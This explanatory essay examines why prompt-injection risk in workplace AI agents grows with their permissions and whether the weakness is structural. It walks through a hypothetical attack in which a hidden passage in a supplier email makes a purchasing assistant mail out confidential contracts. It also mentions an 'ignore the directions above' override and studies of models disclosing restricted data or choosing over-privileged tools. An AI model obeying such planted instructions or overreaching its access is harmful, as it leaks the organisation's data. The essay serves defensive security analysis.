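# Why security risk grows with system access in workplace AI agents, and whether the cause is structural or fixable

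## Workplace agents, permissions and injected instructions

A workplace agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task in steps by calling tools connected to an organisation's email, files or accounts. A tool is a function that the model can call to read data or to act, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list managing calendars, assessing policy documents and generating recommendations for decisions among the likely uses of agents. They add that agents doing such work will need delegated access to several data sources.

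That access also creates a security problem. An agent that handles a company's email reads text written by outsiders, and if it can send email, it can send company data to outsiders. Specialists disagree about how much of this danger is inherent in the technology and how much could be removed by better engineering. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing how a model's output becomes an action and whose permission that action uses.

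### How an agent runs

A language model by itself only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". An ordinary program, called the application, runs the tools. It first sends the model one sequence of text containing the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model replies with either an answer for the user or a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. If the reply is a tool request, the application runs the operation, such as querying a database or sending an email, adds the result to the text and sends the whole sequence back. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool request.

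*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop, but adds that a scheduled job can start an agent with no person present and that a tool can be another agent. The paper is a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

The application, not the model, holds the passwords and opens the files. It carries out any well-formed request from the model unless a developer has written a check that blocks the request.

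A conventional program takes in different kinds of input through separate channels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, that an agent keeps everything in a single context. Separators mark the boundaries between pieces of text, but all the pieces affect the model's output. Wang and colleagues class the operator's and the user's text as trusted and tool results as untrusted, because nobody running the agent fully controls the sources of those results. The application sends the accumulated text back to the model at every turn, so an email fetched early in a task can still affect a tool call many steps later.

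### Whose authority a tool call carries

Whether a mail server gives the application a message depends on the credentials the application presents. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes agents that run from start to finish with no active user from agents that act for a user and carry that user's identity through the task.

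An agent of the latter sort usually gets access through OAuth, the standard behind the screen on which a person allows one application to use an account held with another. The user signs in to an authorisation server and approves the access the agent has requested. The server then issues an access token, a piece of data that the agent presents with each call. In the scheme that Kasselman and colleagues set out, the token identifies both the agent and the user, and typically lists the scope of what the user allowed. Microsoft says that in its own agent service, the agent can reach only resources that the user has consented to and has the right to use. This does limit the agent, but the limit is often broad, since an employee's mailbox may hold ten years of correspondence.

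Some agents run on an API key instead, a long string that a service accepts from whoever presents it. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an antipattern for agents because they don't identify who is using them, usually stay valid for a long time and are awkward to replace. Other agents use a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person and has permissions set by an administrator. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) expects companies in the near term to favour an extended service account whose token also records the agent's model, provider and version. Vendors have also begun to sell identities made for agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, administrators can grant access rights directly to such an identity, and an agent with one can send email from its own mailbox.

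These choices affect what an investigator can find out afterwards. According to South, agents' actions are currently often indistinguishable from their users', so a service's log records what the agent did as the employee's actions. OAuth addresses this with a token field that names the acting party separately from the person who delegated the authority, but many systems do not yet use it.

A harder question is how much access to grant. Least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task needs, requires knowing those needs in advance. Booth and colleagues ask, as an open question, how to apply the rule to an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The project page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI is the page's abbreviation for "Super Intelligence"), still lists the project as soliciting comments.

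### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model do something its user or operator did not ask for. The public history begins in September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted an experiment with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. He asked the model to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the directions above it and output a taunt, and the model did. Goodside then tried a longer prompt with a warning that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model, but the result was the same.

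A day later the programmer Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the flaw prompt injection, after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and a carelessly written program runs them. The two were similar because developers building on GPT-3 were joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company had already reported the problem privately to OpenAI on 3 May of that year. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same order of events.

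In Goodside's experiment, the attacker was the person typing. This is direct prompt injection, and for a translation service it is mostly a nuisance. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this kind, the attacker plants text in content that the model will later retrieve, without using the system themselves. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, and on applications they had built for the purpose. Bing Chat's sidebar could read the page the user had open, and instructions on that page affected the model even when a human visitor could not see them.

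Greshake and colleagues also listed the ways an injection might arrive. An attacker can put it on a public page that a search will turn up, email it to an assistant, or trick a user into pasting it. A short injection can direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The likely targets they named included personal assistants that can read emails, look up personal data and send emails. Three years later, many workplace agents fit that description.

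*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an everyday example of indirect prompt injection. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Research has also moved toward indirect injection, which is the subject of 20 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025. Most users of a workplace agent are employees who don't want to attack it, so the indirect kind matters most here, and "prompt injection" will refer to that kind unless otherwise specified.

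### The confused deputy

Injected instructions are closely related to an older problem in computer security, in which someone who lacks certain privileges tricks a program that has them into using them. Such a program is called a confused deputy. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

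Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

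Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence its makers had attached to it, and no way to specify which one applied to a given write. He rejects having the compiler check file names because customers had good reasons to write to other directories and the list of sensitive files would never be finished. His remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler writes the debugging output with that capability, not its own licence.

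The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its author wrote it, but, as Hardy observes, it became wrong when somebody gave the compiler more access. This is directly relevant to agents.

Like the compiler, an agent holds the company's permissions while working on text from people who have none. People disagree about whether this problem has a remedy as clean as Hardy's. David C, for example, calls language models "inherently confusable".

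### A purchasing assistant and a hostile email

Suppose a manufacturer gives one of its buyers a purchasing assistant. The assistant has tools to do three things: search and read the buyer's mailbox, where suppliers' quotations arrive; read a folder of contracts; and send mail from the buyer's address. It runs on an OAuth token that the buyer approved. This access is reasonable for the job, which is to compare new quotations with the agreed terms and write back to the suppliers.

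The mailbox is a source of untrusted input, meaning content that someone without authority over the agent could have written. The contracts folder also contains untrusted input, because suppliers drafted some of its documents. The mail-sending tool is an outbound route, a way for data to leave the organisation.

1. An outsider posing as a supplier sends the buyer a quotation. Below the prices, perhaps in white type on a white background, is a passage written for the model. It presents itself as a processing rule: before anyone can assess this quotation, the current terms of competing suppliers must go to a certain address for verification.
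2. The buyer, who has not opened the email, asks the assistant to summarise the morning's quotations.
3. The model requests a mailbox search. The application runs it with the buyer's token and adds the emails it finds, including the hostile one, to the text.
4. The model produces its next step from a sequence that now holds the operator's instructions, the buyer's request and the outsider's passage. If it treats the passage as part of the job, it requests the competing contracts.
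5. The application fetches them. The buyer has the right to read these files, so the file store has no reason to refuse.
6. The model requests an email to the outsider's address with the terms in it, and the application sends it.
7. The model writes the summary that the buyer asked for. It may well be accurate.

Nobody stole a password, and the mail server and the file store worked as designed. The assistant makes the same types of tool call on an ordinary day, and the log may show only that the buyer sent an email. The attack succeeds only if the model is fooled at the fourth step, which doesn't always happen, and how often it does has to be measured. The attack also requires a single agent to have access to private data, text from an outsider and a way to send data out, a combination Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

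The attacker needs less access here than in the Tymshare case, because the false supplier needs only the buyer's email address, whereas Hardy's customer needed an account on the machine.

### Hijacking, over-sharing and plain error

The hostile email is an example of hijacking, in which an outsider takes over the agent's actions. To gauge the possible damage, David C suggests imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. More access also worsens two failures that involve no outsider, and discussions of agent security often fail to distinguish all three.

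One failure is over-sharing, in which the agent shows an employee data that the employee should not see. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the buyer's token with the assistant's own identity, gives that identity access to every contract in the company, and adds the assistant to a team chat. A trainee who has no right to open the steel contract asks what the firm pays for steel, and the assistant looks it up and answers. South recommends that an agent's permissions be consistent with those of the people who will see its output, but concedes that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by people with different permissions. In a private session, a delegated token prevents this failure because the assistant can open only what the person asking could open. It does not solve a subtler version that Booth and colleagues raise, in which an agent gathers material from many places and the combined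 answer is more sensitive than any of its parts.

The other is error, in which the agent misreads its task or goes beyond it. For example, the buyer writes "close out last quarter's quotes", meaning file them, and the assistant sends rejections to suppliers whose offers are still open. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent failures, describes an agent that deletes active files because their names match the word "old", and a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls to a service. Both are illustrations, not recorded incidents. A click on a button expresses one definite intention, but when an employee forwards a long email thread with a line of instruction on top, the agent has to work out, as South notes, both what the person wants and how much authority came with the request. A misreading that would only produce a bad summary with read-only tools can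 result in wrong messages to suppliers once the assistant can send mail.

The fixes also differ. A model that no outsider could fool might still have told the trainee the price of steel and rejected the open offers. Matching the agent's permissions to the employee's is the obvious fix for over-sharing, but it would not have helped against the hostile email, because the buyer was entitled to read those contracts and send mail.

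## How added access increases exposure and damage

The attack on the purchasing assistant could work only if the model acted on the hidden passage and the assistant had tools to fetch the contracts and send them out. Risk likewise depends on how likely someone is to mislead the agent and how much damage the agent can then do. The expected loss is that likelihood multiplied by the damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hijacking has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a year and would cost £50,000. The expected loss for the year is £500. If new connections double the chance and triple the cost, the expected loss rises sixfold to £3,000.

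David C uses the same split when he writes that defenders can at best hope to make attacks less likely or less harmful. The damage side is often called the blast radius, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorisation decision is needed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, describes how to calculate it by drawing a graph of who may use what and collecting every resource that the agent's account can reach. A warning in the prompt might make the model more careful, but it doesn't change the blast radius.

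### Inputs, data and actions

Connecting an agent to a new source of untrusted input mainly raises the likelihood of a successful attack, because it gives attackers another place to plant instructions. If the purchasing assistant starts to read trade news as well as email, an outsider who cannot get past the mail filter can try to plant instructions in an article. More inputs also allow more attempts, which makes it more likely that at least one will succeed, even if each has a low chance.

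Connecting a new data store mainly raises the damage an attack can do. The same successful trick does more damage when the assistant can open the payroll, even though that access makes the assistant no easier to fool. New actions also raise the damage by adding ways to cause a loss. An assistant that can only read and send mail can leak a contract, and one that can also approve payments can lose money directly. Removing the ability to change things therefore helps only partly. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, a read-only agent can still disclose anything it can read.

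Real connections often fit more than one category. A mailbox is both an input and a data store. A tool that opens web pages takes in strangers' text and can also send data out, because the agent can write a secret into the address it requests. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes a connector that served as an input, a data store and an output. GitHub, a site where programmers store code, offered a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to a model. Through this server, an agent could read public bug reports that anyone might have written, open private code and publish proposed changes containing what it had found there.

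The number of tools is also a poor guide to how much access an agent has. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which a company can set limits, including which tools are shown to the model, which arguments it may fill in and how much of a record it receives. An agent with an email tool, for example, might be able to write to anyone or only to five suppliers on a list.

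A new data store can increase the possible loss even when the agent gets no new action, because tools the agent already has can now use its contents. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised. Similarly, access to data does not establish which uses of it are authorised. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented customer profiles. Five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models had to prepare a product offer by filling in a tool call. The prompt included a memo, of the kind an attacker might plant, claiming that the offer required the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. An explicit policy restricted the use of those details in 90 of the 120 sessions, and the models broke it in 40 of those 90. Across all sessions, the share with a disclosure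 ranged from 20.8 to 75.0 per cent, depending on the configuration. No data left the test machine, and since every session had the same access, the experiment does not measure whether disclosure grows with access. It does show that an ordinary tool call can disclose data the model has been allowed to see.

### Counting attack paths

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs an input where they can plant text, a data store worth stealing from and an outbound route for the data. The number of distinct combinations is inputs × data stores × outbound routes.

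The purchasing assistant began with two inputs (incoming email and the contracts that suppliers drafted), two data stores (the mailbox and the contracts folder) and one outbound route (email). Suppose the manufacturer then connects the purchasing ledger, which only its own staff can write to, and lets the assistant send calendar invitations to suppliers. Some months later it adds a trade news feed, a folder of design drawings and a tool for uploading documents to a supplier's portal.

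| Assistant's connections | Inputs | Data stores | Outbound routes | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail and contracts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| With ledger and calendar invitations | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| With trade news as well | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| With design drawings as well | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| With portal uploads as well | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |

Three additions, one of each kind, raise the number of paths from 12 to 36 because each new connection combines with all the existing ones. The news feed adds six paths, since an attacker who plants text there could target any of three data stores and send the data out by either of two routes. A connector like GitHub's, which is an input, a data store and an outbound route all at once, would have taken the assistant from 12 paths to 36 in one step, and the person approving it would have seen only one request.

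The number of paths does not measure risk, however, and 36 paths are not three times as dangerous as 12. Planting a passage in a trade magazine is harder than sending an email, the design drawings may be worth more than everything else combined, and a filter may already block some of the routes. The paths also depend on the same model, so a model that detects a trick on one path will probably detect it on the others, and the chances of success do not simply add up. Finally, the formula covers only theft. An attacker who wants the assistant to reject a rival's offer needs only an input and an action, not a way to send data out.

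Software can map what an agent can reach better than a person can by hand, but the map will still contain errors. *PRISM* (2026), which presents a method for trimming agents' tool permissions, checked its graph against 200 randomly drawn configurations. The graph covered 93.8 per cent of what the agent could actually reach. It also overestimated the agent's reach by 0.7 tools on average, mainly because it linked tools that had matching data types but made no sense together.

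### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Because the three numbers are multiplied, setting any one to zero removes every path. This is the idea behind Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. He defines untrusted content as any way for attacker-controlled text or images to reach the model, and external communication as any communication "in a way that could be used to steal your data". If an agent has all three, he argues, an attacker can easily trick it into fetching private data and sending it away. He accepts that the trick won't work every time, but he knows of no reliable way to stop it, so he advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid combining all three.

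External communication is the part people are most likely to overlook. Any tool that can make a web request can send data out, including one that loads an image or shows a link for the user to click. A company could remove the send-mail tool from its assistant without blocking every way out.

A second rule covers more than theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) holds that, "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection", an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

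- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, by deleting a file or placing an order, for example. If a task needs all three properties and the agent cannot start again with an empty context, Meta says the agent should not run autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

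Meta describes a hypothetical Email-Bot that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the contents of the inbox. A developer could let the bot read mail only from trusted senders, which removes its exposure to untrusted input [A], or run it in a test environment with no sensitive data, which removes its access to such data [B]. The developer could also restrict its ability to communicate externally [C] by letting it write only to trusted recipients or by requiring a person to check each draft before it is sent. The first option would hamper a purchasing assistant, because buyers want to hear from new suppliers. An agent may also move between configurations during a session. For example, it could research on the open web and then irreversibly lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

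An earlier version of the rule appears in the guidelines for Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, reports that under a 2019 guideline, programmers should pick no more than two of the following: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. A browser programmer can keep the inputs and the privilege by switching to a safe language, but Meta's version has no equivalent option because no model immune to injection is available yet.

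Willison welcomed Meta's rule because it covered changes as well as theft, but he objected to its diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, pointed out that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even if it has no private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers access to any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without [B] can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to the user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

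The reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply. An assistant that can place orders now has [B] even if it reads nothing confidential, because the ordering system is sensitive. The developer must therefore decide which systems are sensitive before counting the assistant's properties, and a mistake there makes the count wrong.

Both rules also consider only whether an assistant has a type of access, not how much. They treat an assistant with one folder of contracts the same as one with every file in the company, because both have private data, although the second could expose far more. Meta describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege for this sort of reason, and the rule does not cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges.

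### The worst case

David C suggests imagining an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. The damage that attacker could do is the most that a hijacked model could do. The model can act only through operations that the application will carry out, and the attacker could request all of those operations without having to persuade anyone.

This ceiling is useful because it depends only on access, so a company can work it out without knowing how often attacks on the model succeed, which is much harder to establish. It rises with each tool the company adds, even if no attack occurs. But it can't be used as a forecast, because an agent that resists nearly every attack has the same ceiling as one with the same access that resists none.

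A proper calculation of the ceiling includes accounts that nobody connected to the assistant. A criminal with the purchasing assistant's original tools could read the buyer's mail and contracts and write to anyone in the buyer's name. The criminal could also get into the buyer's other accounts, because many online services reset a forgotten password by emailing a link to the account holder. In Willison's example of this attack, a hostile message contains instructions for an assistant to forward its owner's password reset emails and then delete them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes a similar point about backups, where an agent without permission to delete a copy may still be able to delete it indirectly.

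David C also relays a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could already do, so the stranger would gain nothing by hijacking it. Whether an assistant limited in this way could still do its job depends on its design.

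### Experiments that vary access

Everything so far is analysis. A few experiments from 2026 test it by changing an agent's permissions or tools while leaving the model alone.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) comes closest to a clean comparison. It studied coding agents, which read and edit a program's files and run commands. One agent received a repair job and handed parts of it to others. The researchers hid instructions in five kinds of place, such as a comment in the code or the output of a test. They tested each kind of place with five repair tasks and four permission schemes, running every combination three times, for a total of 300 runs, or 75 per scheme.

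Three of the schemes gave the agents broad permissions, either everything the user could do or a single policy for the whole task. The fourth, CapScope, gave each agent only the permissions its part of the task required. Before any agent opened a file, a separate model call used the user's request and the file names to predict which permissions the task would need. Ordinary code then locked these permissions and gave each agent its share. An agent that ran the tests could not edit the source code, so it could not carry out a hidden instruction in the test output to replace a security key.

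Under the broad schemes, the attacker's action succeeded in 33 to 47 of the 75 runs, or 44 to 63 per cent. Under CapScope, it succeeded in 3. CapScope's narrow permissions reduced useful work only slightly, if at all, with 68 successful repairs compared with 68 to 72 under the broad schemes.

The reduction came from limiting damage. Bouras and colleagues state that CapScope does not stop a model from following an injected instruction and only blocks the resulting tool call. This makes the finding more robust in one respect, because rewording an attack cannot grant a missing permission. But the evidence is limited, since the researchers tested their own design on only five small Python repairs. CapScope also does not protect secrets, because an agent allowed to read one file and write another can still move data between them. Such leaks are the larger concern for a workplace agent with a mailbox.

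*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models as network operators, with and without access to a tool for changing equipment configuration. The models also had tools for reading logs and opening tickets. Tickets and alerts contained false orders or false claims of approval. In 240 attack cases, the unprotected models chose an unsafe action 82.5 per cent of the time. Blocking the configuration tool reduced this to 5 per cent, but it also made every legitimate, approved change fail and gave no protection against requests for sensitive information. Larger models would probably start from a lower rate, so the difference between the conditions is more informative than the 82.5 per cent.

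Outbound network access can involve the same trade-off. In a pilot with one model, *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) recorded an unauthorised effect in 7 of 14 attack runs when the agent had no controls. A sandbox that cut off network access reduced this to zero but also blocked both legitimate uploads in the test. Restoring uploads through a layer that checked them let sensitive content reach a permitted destination. With a later combination of controls, the agent produced no unauthorised effects in 14 attack runs and completed all eight ordinary runs, so the trade-off was avoidable in this case. The pilot had too few runs to estimate a general rate reliably.

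Limiting the information a model receives can work as well as limiting its actions. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) compared two designs for an agent that uses a web browser. One planned its actions from the whole page, and in 345 of 546 attacks it copied private data from the page into a box the attacker controlled. The other planned for one element of the page at a time, so the model call that handled the attacker's box did not include the private data. This design copied the data in none of the 546 attacks, although it once proposed typing part of the data. Because the two designs also differ in how they plan, this comparison is weaker evidence about access than the coding experiment.

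These results support the claim that broader permissions increase the damage a misled agent can do. They are weaker evidence on whether an agent with more connections is easier to mislead. *SEAL* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with one of the tools offered to a model, using a single small model and between 3 and 20 tools. An attack tuned for 3 tools became less effective as the number grew and failed completely at 20. Tuning the attack for larger sets raised its success rate at 20 tools from 0 to about 67 per cent. Adding tools therefore hindered an attacker who didn't know the set-up much more than one who did.

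None of these studies measures how the number of successful attacks changes as an office assistant gains connectors one by one. For these assistants, the claim that more access makes a successful attack more likely still rests on reasoning about inputs and on surveys that link privilege with incidents.

### Access that adds little risk

Some access hardly raises the risk of hijacking. If an agent reads only text from people with authority over it, an outsider has nowhere to put an instruction, and the path count is zero however many data stores the agent can reach. Meta describes an internal coding agent like this, which can change production systems but receives only material whose authorship has been checked. It is difficult to keep the number of inputs that outsiders can write to at zero, because some of them look internal. The purchasing assistant's contracts folder, for example, looks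 like internal data, but suppliers wrote part of it.

Wide access can cause harm even when no outsider is involved. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models often picked a more powerful tool than the task required, and did so more often after a temporary failure. For example, an agent that cannot open a file with its ordinary tool may try an administrator tool instead. Removing the unneeded tools prevents this and may have little effect on task success. *PRISM* found no statistically significant drop in task success after trimming permissions, though this does not prove there was no drop.

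Extra access can lower the risk if it lets the system check a claim. Suppose the purchasing assistant can look up suppliers in the company's own records. If a request tells it to send contract terms to a certain address "for verification", it can check the records and find that the address is not on file. Shayoni and colleagues tested something similar. Instead of blocking the tool, they added a gate that compared each proposed change with the approval record, including the device, the exact change and the maintenance window. Unsafe actions fell to 0 in 240, and every approved change went through. The added read access improved safety more than blocking the tool did.

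That result assumes the attacker cannot alter the approval record, but a channel the agent uses for checking can also carry an attacker's input. *ASPI* (2026) tested ten models on office, chat, travel and banking tasks, some of which required the agent to stop and ask for clarification. For most of the models, attacks succeeded more often when the agent was seeking clarification, in all four kinds of task. The gate in the network experiment avoided this weakness because ordinary code checked the approval record, and nothing the attacker wrote could change that record.

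## What "structural" and "incidental" mean

Few people in the dispute deny that a successful attack does more damage when an agent has wider access. The disagreement is about whether engineers can remove the weakness that the attack exploits. A weakness is structural if no fix can remove it without also removing the function that makes the agent useful. It is incidental if a correct implementation removes it with no real loss of function.

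Writers on agents use "structural" more loosely, so two who both call the problem structural may mean different things. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on agents in healthcare, calls prompt injection "a structural feature, not a fixable bug" because a model receives both instructions and data as tokens, the small units of text it processes. Freestone (2026), in *AI Agents Are Creating a New Enterprise Security Gap*, describes a "structural gap" in the permissions companies give their agents, but he says companies have chosen to leave agents ungoverned and can reverse that choice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which several governments' security agencies wrote together, has separate headings for "structural risks" and "privilege risks".

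### Four claims about where the weakness lies

The dispute runs together four claims:

- The model claim is that a language model cannot reliably keep instructions apart from data, so a stranger's text can direct it just as the user's text does.
- The task claim is that useful work means acting on what outsiders write, so an agent that ignored outsiders could not do its job.
- The combination claim is that the danger comes from putting private data, untrusted input and an outbound route together in one agent.
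- The organisation claim is that companies give agents permissions built for human staff, and that vendors have incentives to ship products before securing them.

It is easy to make two of these claims at once. Syed and colleagues attribute prompt injection to models' failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, then add that the problem is more serious for agents because reading emails and web pages is part of their normal work. Both statements may be right, but a better model would fix only the failure to separate instructions from text, and the agent would still have to read the emails.

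Suppose the purchasing assistant in the earlier example used a future model that always recognised which text came from the buyer and refused every command in any other text. The model claim would then be false, but the task claim could still be true. A supplier could write, without giving any command, that the buyer's manager had approved a price increase. The assistant would have to decide whether to rely on that statement, because if it ignored all such statements, it would miss the true ones.

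The model claim can also be true of an assistant when the task claim is false. For example, an assistant that only adds up figures in the purchasing ledger may run on a model that is very easy to trick, but its work involves no text from outsiders because only the manufacturer's own staff can write to the ledger.

Whether the combination claim holds depends on whether the company can divide the job. One assistant could extract prices from the quotations and pass only the numbers to a second assistant that holds the contracts. No single agent would then both read suppliers' text and hold the contracts. A buyer who only wants a price comparison would lose little, but one who wants the assistant to negotiate contract terms by email would lose its main use.

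The organisation claim can also be true or false regardless of the others. Overly broad permissions explain how the trainee learned the price of steel, but not how the hostile email worked.

People usually make the organisation claim to argue that the weakness is incidental, since a company can change its permissions. But if vendors gain by shipping early, badly secured agents will keep appearing even though each one is fixable. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* quotes a September 2025 complaint of this kind from *The Economist*, which said that the industry was releasing powerful new tools with the lethal trifecta built in instead of locking its systems down.

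### Three tests for a flaw

Three questions help to classify a particular flaw:

1. Does a patch remove it?
2. Does the same kind of flaw return elsewhere?
3. Does the fix cost function that the user wanted?

The question about function matters most because the definition of "structural" depends on it. A flaw can recur just because programmers keep making an avoidable mistake, so recurrence alone doesn't make it structural. The answers to all three questions are the same for SQL injection and memory corruption, two older security problems, although memory corruption takes far more work to eliminate. For phishing, the answers about patches and lost function are different.

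#### SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which programmers prevent with parameterised queries. A parameterised query sends the website's command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. This patch removes the flaw without removing any of the website's functions, but models have no equivalent fix.

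The same flaw still appeared on one site after another. According to David C, researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few protected them. It took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults, and he says the flaw is now rare in websites.

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) seems to suggest otherwise, since it ranks SQL injection second, up from third the year before. MITRE, a US non-profit, compiled the ranking from the causes of 39,080 catalogued vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed*. The two accounts may be compatible, because the ranking compares types of flaw across all kinds of software, including obscure and badly maintained programs, and doesn't show what share of websites are vulnerable.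 Still, SQL injection can safely be called rare only on websites built with modern defaults.

#### Memory corruption

A memory-corruption bug lets a program write outside the block of memory reserved for some data, or keep using a block after giving it up. An attacker who controls what the program writes can sometimes take over the machine. Patches fix individual bugs, but new ones keep appearing. MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* ranked out-of-bounds writes second and counted 18 that attackers were known to have exploited, compared with 4 for SQL injection. Out-of-bounds writes still ranked fifth in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*.

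Fixes for the whole class exist. Some programming languages prevent most of these errors, and David C points to a feature of ARM processors that tags memory by purpose and enforces the separation. By the definition above, the bugs are incidental, because fixing them takes away no feature that users wanted. They have lasted so long partly because eliminating them is very expensive, mainly for the people who have to rewrite old code or replace hardware.

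#### Phishing

Phishing is the use of messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Filters stop many of these messages, but no patch stops people from believing a plausible lie, and phishing occurs wherever people read messages. Stopping it completely would mean forbidding staff to act on anything a stranger sends, and most businesses could not work that way.

Better technical checks don't remove the problem either. Freestone describes a campaign in which criminals created fraudulent organisations on OpenAI's platform and invited cybersecurity firms to join them. The invitations came from an OpenAI address and passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, the standard checks that an email comes from the domain it names. The checks correctly verified the domain, but they could not establish whether the organisation behind the invitation was honest. Of the three older problems, only phishing fits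 the definition of structural.

#### Flaws in agents

Whether a patch fixes an agent's flaw depends on how one describes the flaw. Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in which researchers showed that a chatbot or assistant could leak data in this way. He says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route by which the data left. Such a patch can stop one product from leaking data through an image link, but the model still acts on a stranger's text.

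The same kind of flaw also recurs across many companies' products in the list. Recurrence alone doesn't make a flaw structural, because SQL injection recurred in the same way and isn't structural.

Retraining is the closest thing to a patch for the model itself, but it can fail to cover new attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a test by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They used two automated tools to collect successful attacks on a small model, then retrained one copy of the model on each collection. The most effective of three new attacks hijacked the copy trained on 7,132 examples in 19 of 40 tasks, but hijacked the copy trained on 4,282 examples in only 11. The researchers think the larger collection was mostly a few tricks in many wordings.

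Those 40 tasks were known weak spots, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary risk. The researchers also built a training method that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. After that training, attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries succeeded on at most 10 per cent of the same tasks. Some of the recurrence therefore came from poor retraining, though better retraining did not end it.

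Some fixes make an agent less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, for example, limits the network requests through which ChatGPT could send data to an attacker. Willison quotes the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, who says the mode "has some tradeoffs on functionality and utility" and is not meant for everyone. A user who never needs the agent to contact outside systems loses very little, so the same weakness can be structural for one job and incidental for another.

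### What the two words do not imply

A structural weakness need not be permanent. David C describes current models as unable to separate instructions from data. A different kind of model might not share this weakness, although he thinks it may never go away completely. An incidental weakness can last a long time, as SQL injection has for nearly 30 years.

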